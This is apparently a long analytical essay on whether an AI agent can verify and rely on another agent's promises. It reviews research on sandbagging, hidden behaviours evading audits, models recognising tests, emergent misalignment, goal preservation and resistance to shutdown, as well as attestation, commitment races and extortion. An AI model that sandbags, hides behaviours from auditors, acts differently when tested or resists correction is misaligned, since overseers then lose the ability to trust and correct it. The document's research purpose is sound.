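The method also produces false reports. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below their ability. These models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, but models that don't sandbag also did so in 15.8% of theirs. A model's description of itself also doesn't necessarily come from introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can explain their own internal numbers better than other models can, but attributes this to the fact that they already work with those numbers in the same form.

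In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained a fresh copy of the underlying model on a secretive model's answers to ordinary requests, then questioned the copy in place of the secretive model. The copy learned about the hidden behaviour more readily than it learned to conceal it. Given three answers to direct questions and no list of possible behaviours, an auditor identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour 78% of the time for the copies and 38% of the time for the originals.

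A model with no planted behaviour can also seem to confess to one. Prasanna and colleagues trained another copy on answers from such a model, and had a judge compare what the copy said with each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench. When the copy was questioned directly, the judge counted at most 1.5% of its answers as confessions to any one of 12 behaviours, but up to 16.5% for each of the other two. The copy often made up a goal when pressed to name one, and made-up goals such as keeping users engaged partly matched those two behaviours.

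### How the model behaves in tests

Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The success rate rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which has another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. The gains came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. For models trained on example conversations and then trained more thoroughly against disclosure, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours planted by such narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge from ordinary training.

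An audit that includes innocent models is a better guide for A, which has to decide whom to trust. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave auditors five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were innocent but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three innocent models. They then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models. This exposed the missed sandbagger, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly.

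Retraining was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one correct worked example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The people who built the models had also designed them to defeat the auditors. A counterpart that profits from A's trust, or the counterpart's developer, might do the same.

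### What the internal states show

Inspectors with access to the weights can also examine the numbers a model computes as it runs. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that tests without such access are unlikely to uncover a sophisticated secret loyalty, and that access often reveals hidden triggers the tests miss. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for reading or altering internal states helped the auditor with some models, but with models trained more thoroughly against disclosure, the auditor did slightly worse using these tools than using conversation alone. The two findings are compatible because conversation is enough to find some of the behaviours in AuditBench, such as flattery, which appear in ordinary answers, but it may never elicit a behaviour that needs a secret trigger.

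*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal states into words. One copy of the model turns a list of internal numbers into a short description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies until the reconstruction is close.

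Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model whose dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, came from a single hidden motivation. Auditors who could read these descriptions found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, while auditors with other tools found it in under 3%. Neither group had the model's training data. In earlier experiments, successful tools had helped auditors trace the odd habits back to the training data, which a counterpart such as A is unlikely to have.

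A description can be false even if it allows a close reconstruction. Anthropic found descriptions that mentioned phrases absent from the text the model was reading. An inspector can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but can't check a description of the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

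Comparing a model with an earlier version can narrow the search. Kocher and colleagues compared the probabilities that two versions assign to the same next words, and found words related to about a third of one model's planted biases. Comparisons of internal states need more care. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of an internal pattern associated with confessing past faults that appears in a retrained model but not in the original. The pattern may not affect what the retrained model does, and the original may represent the same thing in another form.

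### When a model recognises the test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) states that leading models can often tell when they are being evaluated. If B pays whenever it recognises a test, its perfect record shows only that it pays under test. B then has what Duclaux and colleagues call an undetectable deviation, and A's testing can't make cooperation stable in the base game. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model would behave differently outside it, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

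A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it suspects a test. Anthropic looked for unwritten suspicions in its Claude models by translating their internal states into text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the translations showed signs that Claude recognized the test 16% of the time, although it never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a set of coding problems and below 1% in real conversations. The translations can be wrong, but the large difference between tests and real use suggests that they detect something real.

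Written reasoning can still incriminate a model. Levine notes that investigators of a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face relied on transcripts in which AI agents reasoned about how to carry it out. If B writes "I will keep the computing time once the dataset arrives", A has a good reason to refuse. A learns much less from the absence of such a statement, because B's reasoning may not appear in what it writes.

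### False trust and missed agreements

Suppose A faces many agents like B, 70% of which will not pay. A gains 2 from a payer and loses 1 to a non-payer, so delivering to everyone would cost it 0.1 on average. Now suppose an audit catches 58% of non-payers but also wrongly flags half of the payers. (The first rate matches the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' test, while the second is only an assumption for the example.) If A delivers only to agents that pass, its average gain is

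0.3 × 0.5 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.42 × 1 = 0.006.

The audit is barely worth having. If it wrongly flagged only 10% of payers, the gain would be 0.246, so reducing false alarms can matter as much as catching more cheats.

If only half the agents were non-payers, A would do better to ignore the original audit. It would gain 0.5 on average by delivering to everyone, but only 0.29 by delivering just to agents that pass it. A loses 2 when it turns away a payer and 1 when it trusts a non-payer, so missing an agreement is the worse mistake here. If A lost 20 by trusting a non-payer, it would have to be more than 91% sure of being paid before delivering.

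The rates will change if non-payers can respond to the audit. An agent that cheats gets 3 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so it or its developer has a strong reason to learn what the auditors look for. Suppose the non-payers in the first example adopt training that reduces the audit's success rate from 58% to 22%. A then loses 0.246 on average by trusting agents that pass, and should stop delivering. A should therefore judge an audit by how well it detects the agents hardest to catch, just as Gauthier's constrained maximizers need their detection to keep up with the best imitators.

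### Promises narrower than an objective

A only needs to know whether B will release the computing time when this dataset arrives, not everything B wants. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) treats narrow claims like this as statistical hypotheses. One of its examples is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time. A could likewise test the hypothesis that B withholds the computing time on at least 1% of deliveries, and reject it after B releases the time for 300 deliveries in a row. If A tests many such hypotheses, it will reject some by mistake, so it should also control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of its rejections that are wrong.

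Such a test still depends on B behaving normally while A watches. Kane and colleagues offer a way to look for a named behaviour without knowing what triggers it. They train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small fraction of its weights change. A model that already has the hidden behaviour picks it up faster than one that doesn't.

Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training just 5% of the trainable weights brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as full training did. It brought out none of two behaviours the model was not known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. A could use the method to look for "accepts delivery and doesn't pay", if B's owner let A retrain a copy of B. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic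 audit.

B's owner could also put the computing time under the control of a short program that A can read, so that B's objective no longer affects whether A receives it. However, this protects A only against a failure to release the time as agreed. B could still sell a copy of the dataset to A's competitor, so A would need a separate safeguard against that. A also needs evidence that the program it read is the one controlling the machines when the dataset arrives.

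## Whether a verified objective still binds an agent that learns or is modified

Suppose A has inspected B, is satisfied, and agrees to deliver the dataset in a month. Four things can happen before B has to pay. B may learn new facts. Its developer may train it further, causing its objective to drift. Its operator may replace it with another model, or give the same model new instructions. Or B may alter itself. The last three can make A's findings out of date, but new facts can lead B to break its promise even if every finding remains true.

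### New facts and an unchanged objective

Suppose B is an act-utilitarian that has promised A computing time worth 3 to A. A medical team could use the same time to test a treatment, which would be worth 6 if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't. When B makes the promise, it gives the treatment a 10% chance of working, so the team's use is worth 0.6 on average and B intends to keep its promise. A week later, a trial elsewhere raises B's estimate to 60%. The team's use is now worth 3.6 on average, so B gives the team the computing time, even though B's objective and its way of choosing are still the ones A inspected.

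If A also knows B's beliefs, it can calculate an upper limit on this risk. B breaks the promise only if its estimate rises above 3/6, or 50%. If B updates its beliefs correctly, its possible future estimates must average its current 10%. By B's own reckoning, the chance that its estimate rises above 50% is therefore at most 10/50, or 20%. This limit applies only to a rival use that A already knows about.

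A selfish B needs no medical team, because the news that A has delivered is enough. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses a puzzle with the same structure, called *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, who predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory refuses.

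Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned how things turned out. An updateless agent pays the $10. If A can read how B decides before A delivers, an updateless B also gives A the time, because a policy of giving it is worth 2 to B and a policy of keeping it is worth 0. A would then have to verify B's decision theory as well as its objective.

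Even an updateless agent may respond to evidence. Demski and colleagues describe a variation in which the coin is biased and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. An updateless agent also relies on its earliest beliefs, which Demski and colleagues concede could be almost anything in an agent that has not yet had time to think.

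### Why an agent would protect its objective

B may at least keep the objective that A inspected. Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would try to preserve its objective. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) illustrates the reasoning with a machine that has the objective of making paperclips and could switch to making thumbtacks. The machine would still be using its current objective when it evaluated the switch, so it would compare how many paperclips each objective would lead to and would probably keep the one it has.

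Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this into a formal result. They concluded that the ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges them by its current objective. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind the result and some learning agents that violate them:

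- The agent predicts future outcomes and evaluates them by its current objective. "Model-free" agents, which learn what tends to earn reward without predicting what will happen, don't do this.
- The agent can predict how a modification will change its later behaviour. Agents that use Q-learning, a common training method, fail here.
- The objective does not itself favour being changed. An objective that the agent has learned from data might.

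A verified objective continues to bind an agent that can modify itself only if the agent also chooses well. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that an agent that optimizes imperfectly can move away from its original objective exponentially fast as it modifies itself, whereas an agent that only lacks knowledge does not.

Meeting all these conditions secures B's objective but not A's payment, because the promise is not part of the objective. A selfish B that preserves its objective perfectly will still want to keep the computing time after delivery.

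Omohundro mentions an exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict may gain by adding a new value to its objective and showing the change to its opponent, because the new value makes a commitment credible. B could do something similar. Without any change, B gets 2 by handing over the time after delivery and 3 by keeping it. If B adds a value of 1.5 for keeping its word, handing over the time is worth 3.5, so A can deliver. B then ends with 2 instead of 0 by its old objective. As with the new preferences Macintosh proposed, B has no wish to change back later.

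Goal preservation now helps A, but B will still break its word if it gains enough by doing so. If a customer appears who would make keeping the time worth 4 to B, B will keep it and break its word, even though its new objective hasn't changed.

Omohundro expects such a system to treat barriers to its plans as problems to solve, and to resist being switched off. An agent like that might protect A's payment from its own operator. But safety researchers want AI systems to be *corrigible*, which Demski and colleagues describe as not interfering when a human sets out to modify them. If B is corrigible, A can rely on B's promise only to the extent that it can rely on the people who can modify B.

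### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

To preserve its objective, an agent has to judge whether a new version of itself will pursue that objective. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the most straightforward version.

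Suppose B takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system S, that the action is safe. B is considering a successor that will follow the same rule and use the same system.

1. B cannot check the successor's acts one by one, because the successor will face situations that B can't foresee. It needs a general proof that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. B knows that the successor will act only if S proves that the act is safe.
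3. To conclude that the act *is* safe, B needs to prove in S that if S proves an act safe, then it is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this only for acts that it can already prove safe. B therefore has no general proof.

Löb's theorem, which allows two FairBots to cooperate, here prevents an agent from trusting a successor whose system is as strong as its own. B could approve a successor that used a weaker system, but that successor could approve only one whose system was weaker still.

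There are several partial answers. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose knowledge is always true but who do not always know whether they know something, and gives them a logic in which the theorem can't be derived. This removes the obstacle but doesn't prove that any particular successor is safe. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats full certification of a successor as impossible. It regards probabilistic methods as a partial workaround and settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

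Demski and colleagues reach a more positive result. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Under five assumptions, they prove that an agent following Dai's original version of updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to modify itself. Roughly, if the later self will choose the best act anyway, forcing an act in advance can't do better.

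The assumptions are strong. One is that each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. Another is that the agent knows how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you have found it. A third rules out cases where the agent's earlier and later selves fail to coordinate and settle on the worse of two outcomes, as Whiff and Poof can.

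Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches. Even a complete theorem of this kind would show A only that B would not choose to change itself, and B's developer might still change it.

### What further training can do

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that retraining B to write better code could also change whether it pays its debts, even though the developer doesn't intend this.

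In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, the model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself.

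The researchers also trained a model to write flawed code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but only when the trigger was present. An inspector who repeated the original tests after the update without knowing the trigger would not have detected the misalignment.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that reading the new training data may not help either. They told a "teacher" copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a fresh "student" copy on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. A teacher trained on insecure code also passed on some of its misalignment through lists of numbers. The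 effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

Neither experiment tested promises, and both used training that the researchers had designed to reveal an effect, so they don't show how often an ordinary update would stop B from paying. Their results still mean that a developer can't assume B will keep paying just because the new data has nothing to do with payment.

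### Matching the running version to the inspected one

B's operator can also alter how B behaves without changing its weights. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model from an *agent instance*, the model as set up for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. Two instances of one model can act quite differently. The operator might add a line to B's instructions telling it to stop honouring old agreements, and the weights would still be identical to those A examined.

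A therefore needs evidence about everything that affects B's choice. The simplest tool is a *cryptographic fingerprint*, a short string of characters computed from a file, which takes very little computation. Changing one weight or one word of the instructions changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. But if A receives the fingerprint from B's owner, the owner could send the old fingerprint and run something else.

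Hardware *attestation* addresses this. A secure processor computes the fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one from its inspection. The slowdown is modest. In a 2024 benchmark by Jianwei Zhu and colleagues, the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. But A has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences against anyone with physical access to it, who will often be B's owner. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

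A *zero-knowledge proof* of inference relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. B's owner publishes a fingerprint of the weights, keeps the weights secret, and produces a proof that those weights compute a given output from a given input. A can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes a lot of computation. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that producing proofs made models the size of GPT-2 run 10 to 20 times slower. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. Proofs have probably become faster since, but at these speeds few people would prove every step of a long task.

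Similar proofs can cover training, which would let B's owner show that the new version was trained from the old one with a stated method and stated data. In 2024, a system called Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take more than ten days, and language models are thousands of times larger.

Signed credentials provide another kind of evidence. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that state which person an agent acts for and what that person has permitted it to do. Such credentials would have helped in the simulated company where agents offered favours that no employee had authorised. In August 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) listed common standards for agent identity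 among the gaps that remained.

| Tool | What A can establish | What A still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Two files are identical | Which file is running |
| Hardware attestation | A chip loaded the inspected software | Whether someone has tampered with the chip |
| Proof of inference | An output came from the inspected weights | Whether the input was genuine, and whether B will act on the output |
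| Proof of training | The new weights came from the stated data and method | How the training changed B's behaviour |
| Delegation credential | Whom B acts for and what it may do | What B will choose to do |

All of these tools concern identity, authority or correct execution. They preserve the value of an earlier inspection but can't make up for a poor one. If B was always going to keep the computing time, perfect attestation would only show A that the same untrustworthy agent was still running.

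Sun and colleagues describe a less resource-intensive alternative, which is to monitor agents and penalise those caught cheating. If B gains 1 by not paying and A can check 5% of cases, a penalty above 20 is enough to deter B. The method works badly when cheating is occasionally worth far more than usual, because a single opportunity worth 100 would require a penalty above 2,000. Sun and colleagues mention losses of $20 million from commitments with this weakness.

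### How long an inspection lasts

When A can't confirm that B is unchanged, it has to estimate how quickly its inspection goes out of date. Suppose B is certain to pay when A inspects it, and each later update has a 5% chance of permanently changing B so that it no longer pays. The chance that B still pays after n updates is 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after 13 updates and 49% after 14. If A gains 1 when B pays and loses 1 when it doesn't, A should stop relying on the inspection at the fourteenth update.

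The number of updates A can accept depends heavily on the stakes. In the dataset case, A gains 2 or loses 1, so it needs only a one-in-three chance of payment and can rely on B through 21 updates. If A stood to lose 20 instead, it would need a 91% chance of payment and could accept only one update. The limit covers all updates before B pays, including any after A delivers.

The calculation treats every update as equally risky. Suppose instead that half of all developers never cause the problem, and the other half cause it in 10% of updates. The average risk at the first update is still 5%, but after 14 updates the chance of payment is 61%, and it never falls below 50%. Knowing who maintains B may therefore be as useful to A as knowing how many updates there have been.

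### Keeping the assurance current

The simplest remedy is an expiry date. A's approval could lapse after 13 updates, or as soon as B's fingerprint changes. Chan and colleagues note that claims about an agent's future behaviour can become outdated the longer it operates, and that a certificate system needs a way to revoke them. An expiry date is useful only if somebody checks properly before renewing the approval. As a warning, Chan and colleagues cite a company then called TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that the certified sites were *less* trustworthy than others.

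Repeated audits help more when they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose the 5% risk is unchanged and A audits B after each of 14 updates, using a test that catches 58% of non-payers and never flags a payer. If each audit is an independent chance to catch a non-payer, an agent that passes all 14 has a 96% chance of paying. If a non-payer that passes one audit passes all later ones, the chance is 69%, the same as with a single audit just before delivery.

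Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that if updates can be arbitrary programs, no automatic check can always reach a decision and accept exactly the updates that are improvements. Someone could write an update that runs the check on its own code, then behaves badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so either decision would be wrong. The result still holds if the check can use randomness and err up to a third of the time.

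A gate can avoid this by using only a limited set of tests that always finish. But Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the test score rises at every step while the true score falls. For example, suppose A tests ten kinds of delivery, and each update makes B pay for one more of these but stop paying for two kinds that A doesn't test. After ten updates, B has a perfect test score but pays for ten fewer kinds of delivery overall.

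These results are less of a problem for A than they may seem, because A doesn't need a gate that accepts every good update. It can refuse any version whose fingerprint has changed. This rejects many harmless updates, but A never relies on a version it hasn't inspected.

For the same reason, B's owner might freeze the part of B that handles this agreement and update everything else. The inspected version would then stay in charge of the payment until the deal was complete. The frozen part would still learn new facts, so if it were act-utilitarian, it could still give the machines to the medical team. It would also need to keep control of the machines. Chan and colleagues point out that when a commitment depends on an agent's weights, its user can shut the agent down.

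A clause that binds successors is meant to make the promise survive an update. B's code could be written to accept a new version only if it contained the payment rule word for word. But as with M and its override, the check would have to cover any new code that could prevent the rule from running. Alternatively, the promise could bind B's owner, whichever version is in use. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to a legally responsible person or company for purposes like this. Binding the owner may be the most practical remedy where courts work, but it relies on outside enforcement, which is missing by assumption in the dataset case.

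The remaining remedy is to have a fixed program carry out the agreement. Attestation can cover all of a short program, and retraining B doesn't change that program. Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, already work this way for digital payments. Their main limitation, according to Chan and colleagues, is access to facts about the world. A contract can hold B's deposit, but it needs reliable information about whether the dataset was clean and whether A received its computing time. Sun and colleagues add that the operators who process such contracts can profit by reading other people's commitments and acting just before they are carried out.

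A fixed program also can't respond when a better use of the time really does turn up. If the medical team's use becomes worth 3.6, a program that always gives A the time wastes 0.6. A and B could agree to let B reclaim the time if it pays A 3 from its deposit. An act-utilitarian B would then help the medical team, and A would be no worse off than if B had kept its promise.

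## Threats, unfair terms and harm to outsiders

A fixed program can enforce harsh terms as reliably as fair ones. In the base game, Tennenholtz's method can enforce terms under which B always cooperates while A cooperates only half the time. A then gets 2.5 and B gets 0.5, which B accepts because it would get at most 0 by refusing.

A can demand even more. If A's program cooperates with probability x, B gets an average of 2x − (1 − x), or 3x − 1, by complying. This is above 0 as long as x is above 1/3, so A can take almost 2.67 and leave B with almost nothing. If B's program cooperated with every program, A could switch to one that always defects and get 3, leaving B with −1. B's program should therefore cooperate only with the exact program A has offered. The two programs then form a program equilibrium, just as two copies of M do.

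### Two incompatible demands

Tennenholtz's theorem shows that both the fair and the unfair terms are stable, but it doesn't show which ones A and B will reach. Suppose each can submit one of two programs. The demanding program insists on the half-the-time terms. The accommodating program accepts those terms from a demanding program and always cooperates with another accommodating program. Both defect against any other program. A's payoff comes first.

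| | B accommodates | B demands |
|---|---|---|
| **A accommodates** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **A demands** | 2.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Mutual inspection has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game of Chicken. Each player does best by demanding if the other gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version in which the outcome when neither gives way is much worse.

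| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A dares** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

If A thinks B will swerve with probability p, A expects 14p − 9 from daring and 2p + 1 from swerving, so it should dare when p is above 5/6. Suppose each player is 90% sure that the other will swerve. Each expects 3.6 from daring, so both dare and get −9. Each chose well given its beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. Using programs that read each other doesn't prevent this if each player expects the other to swerve and so submits a program that dares whatever it reads.

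The players could agree beforehand to toss a coin to decide who dares, which would give each an average of 3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that a player who expects to get 5 anyway will turn this down. A player who doesn't expect to get 5 also has a reason to say that it does, because this might frighten the other into swerving.

### The race to commit first

In a game of Chicken, if B has not yet committed to anything and A can show B a program that always dares, B will swerve. Kokotajlo (2019) worries in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents will therefore hurry to commit before they have thought carefully. His argument concerns agents that maximize outcomes and don't care whether somebody's past malice produced their current options. He calls such agents bullies and cowards because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats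 themselves.

Being first in this race depends on how much an agent has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, more than just on clock time. An agent that works out what its counterpart will commit to, even without receiving a message, is already in the position of the driver who has seen the other throw away the steering wheel. Learning more can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, which gives it a reason to commit while it still knows little.

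Agents may end up in a disastrous conflict even if both mean well. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for a fair division, but they can give different results. Suppose A and B are dividing 12 hours of machine time. A can use all 12 hours, B can use only 6, and each usable hour is worth 1 to the agent that gets it. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 6 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have had, so A gets 8 hours and B gets 4. If A has committed to the second formula and B to the first, they demand 14 hours in total, and each punishes the other for what it sees as bullying.

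Kokotajlo argues that capable agents could foresee this and still not avoid it, because each gains individually by committing early, even though all would gain if everyone learned more first. He also thinks the rarity of costly fights among people offers limited reassurance, because people can't rewrite themselves to carry out a devastating punishment. But he doesn't claim that disaster is likely, and says he isn't certain the problem is a big one.

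One remedy for incompatible commitments is to leave them open to revision. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) considers two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. The systems could instead promise to lower their demands if those demands prove incompatible. DiGiovanni worries that an agent known to back down invites high demands. In Chicken, for example, a program that dares unless its counterpart is certain to dare will always swerve against one that always dares.

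B can accept unfair terms some of the time, rather than always accepting or always refusing them. Suppose B's program accepts A's demand for 2.5 with probability 3/4 and otherwise defects, which leaves both with 0. A then expects 1.875 from making the demand, less than the 2 it would get from fair terms. If A makes the demand anyway, B still expects 0.375. This works only if A learns of B's policy before committing. It also requires some agreement about what is fair, although a small disagreement would cause only occasional clashes.

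DiGiovanni also raises a more speculative possibility, that advanced AI systems could make commitments that depend on the beliefs and decision theory behind each other's commitments. For example, B might refuse any demand that A made only because A expected B to yield. A would then gain nothing by rushing to commit, provided it knew about B's policy beforehand. But A's program shows only what A has committed to, so B would also need a trustworthy record of A's reasoning. If A had already committed in the mistaken belief that B would yield, B would refuse and cause the crash.

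*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in April 2025 that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its counterpart. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post now claims only that its method might keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

### Threatening an agent that cares about others

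An act-utilitarian is unusually vulnerable to threats, because anyone who can harm somebody can put pressure on it. Suppose B is a known act-utilitarian and is about to give A a night of computing time worth 3 units of welfare to A. A third agent, C, threatens to wipe a clinic's records unless it gets the time instead. The time would be worth 1 unit to C, and wiping the records would do 10 units of harm, including 1 to C itself. Giving in reduces total welfare by 2, while letting C carry out the threat reduces it by 10, so B gives in. If B were selfish and had no interest in the clinic, C would have no reason to threaten it this way. C could even threaten to injure itself, since an act-utilitarian counts C's welfare too.

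Transparency helps C in two ways. C can inspect B's objective, learn that B will accept any loss smaller than 10, and set its demand accordingly. C can also use a visible program to make its threat credible. Without one, C would have no reason to wipe the records after B refused, because it would lose 1 and gain nothing. An owner can withhold information about its system's objective, since, as Oesterheld pointed out to Filan, whoever deploys an AI system may decline to say anything about how it works.

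B has an ordinary utilitarian reason to refuse if others will hear about the case. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, giving in affects the victim most strongly by encouraging other extortionists. If paying C leads to n similar threats, and B pays each time, B loses 2(1 + n) in total. Refusing is better when n is above 4. If C will never return and nobody else will find out, n is 0 and B pays.

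B could do better by first putting the computing time under the control of a program that never releases it in response to a threat. If C reads this program before making the threat, it has nothing to gain by threatening. Some threateners will already have committed or will misread the program, so some threats may still be carried out. If a share k of all potential threateners carry out their threats, B loses 10k on average for each potential threat, compared with 2 if it gives in. The policy is better if k is below 1/5.

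So act-utilitarianism can require B to *adopt* the policy. But if C has already bound itself to wipe the records, an act-utilitarian that can still choose will accept a loss of 2 to prevent a loss of 10. B can therefore follow the policy only if it can give up the later choice, for example by handing it to a program that B can't override. An updateless agent could refuse without such a program, but it wouldn't be an outcome-maximizer in the sense used here, because it doesn't choose the best act at each moment.

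Utilitarians need not calculate every choice as it arises. *The Abusability Objection* describes a plausible utilitarian decision procedure that includes cultivating virtues, and firmness towards extortionists might be one of them. But this firmness would deter C only if C knew that B decides this way. If C had verified only that B wants the greatest total good, it would still expect B to pay, and might commit itself to carrying out the threat.

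It is also hard to specify which demands B should refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same basic payoff structure as ordinary bargaining, but giving in to extortion encourages further harm, while successful bargaining encourages trade. Suppose C stores the clinic's records for a fee and will delete them if nobody pays. B's payoffs could be the same as before, but paying C would be ordinary business. To tell the cases apart, B has to know what C would do if B could not pay. An extortionist would leave the records alone, while a storage company would delete them. A rule of refusing both could do a great deal of harm.

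### Making a clash less costly

Agents that can't agree on who should give way may still be able to agree on what happens if nobody does. A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents act that produce a Pareto improvement no matter how the agents would otherwise have played. The agents don't have to predict the original outcome or agree on what is fair.

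*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. The owners meet only if both assistants choose the same one of three possible slots.

| | B chooses slot 1 | B chooses slot 2 | B chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
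| **A chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A insists on slot 1 and B on slot 2, both get 0. Each could put its original program inside a *renegotiation program*, which works as follows.

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it runs its original program.
2. If so, it works out which slots the two original programs would choose against each other.
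3. If the slots differ and both renegotiation programs name the same replacement, it chooses that replacement. Otherwise, it keeps its original choice.

Suppose both players name slot 3 as the replacement for any mismatch. When A insists on slot 1 and B on slot 2, each now gets 1 instead of 0. If both original programs choose slot 1, that choice stands and A still gets 3. Whatever the original programs are, neither player does worse than without the replacement.

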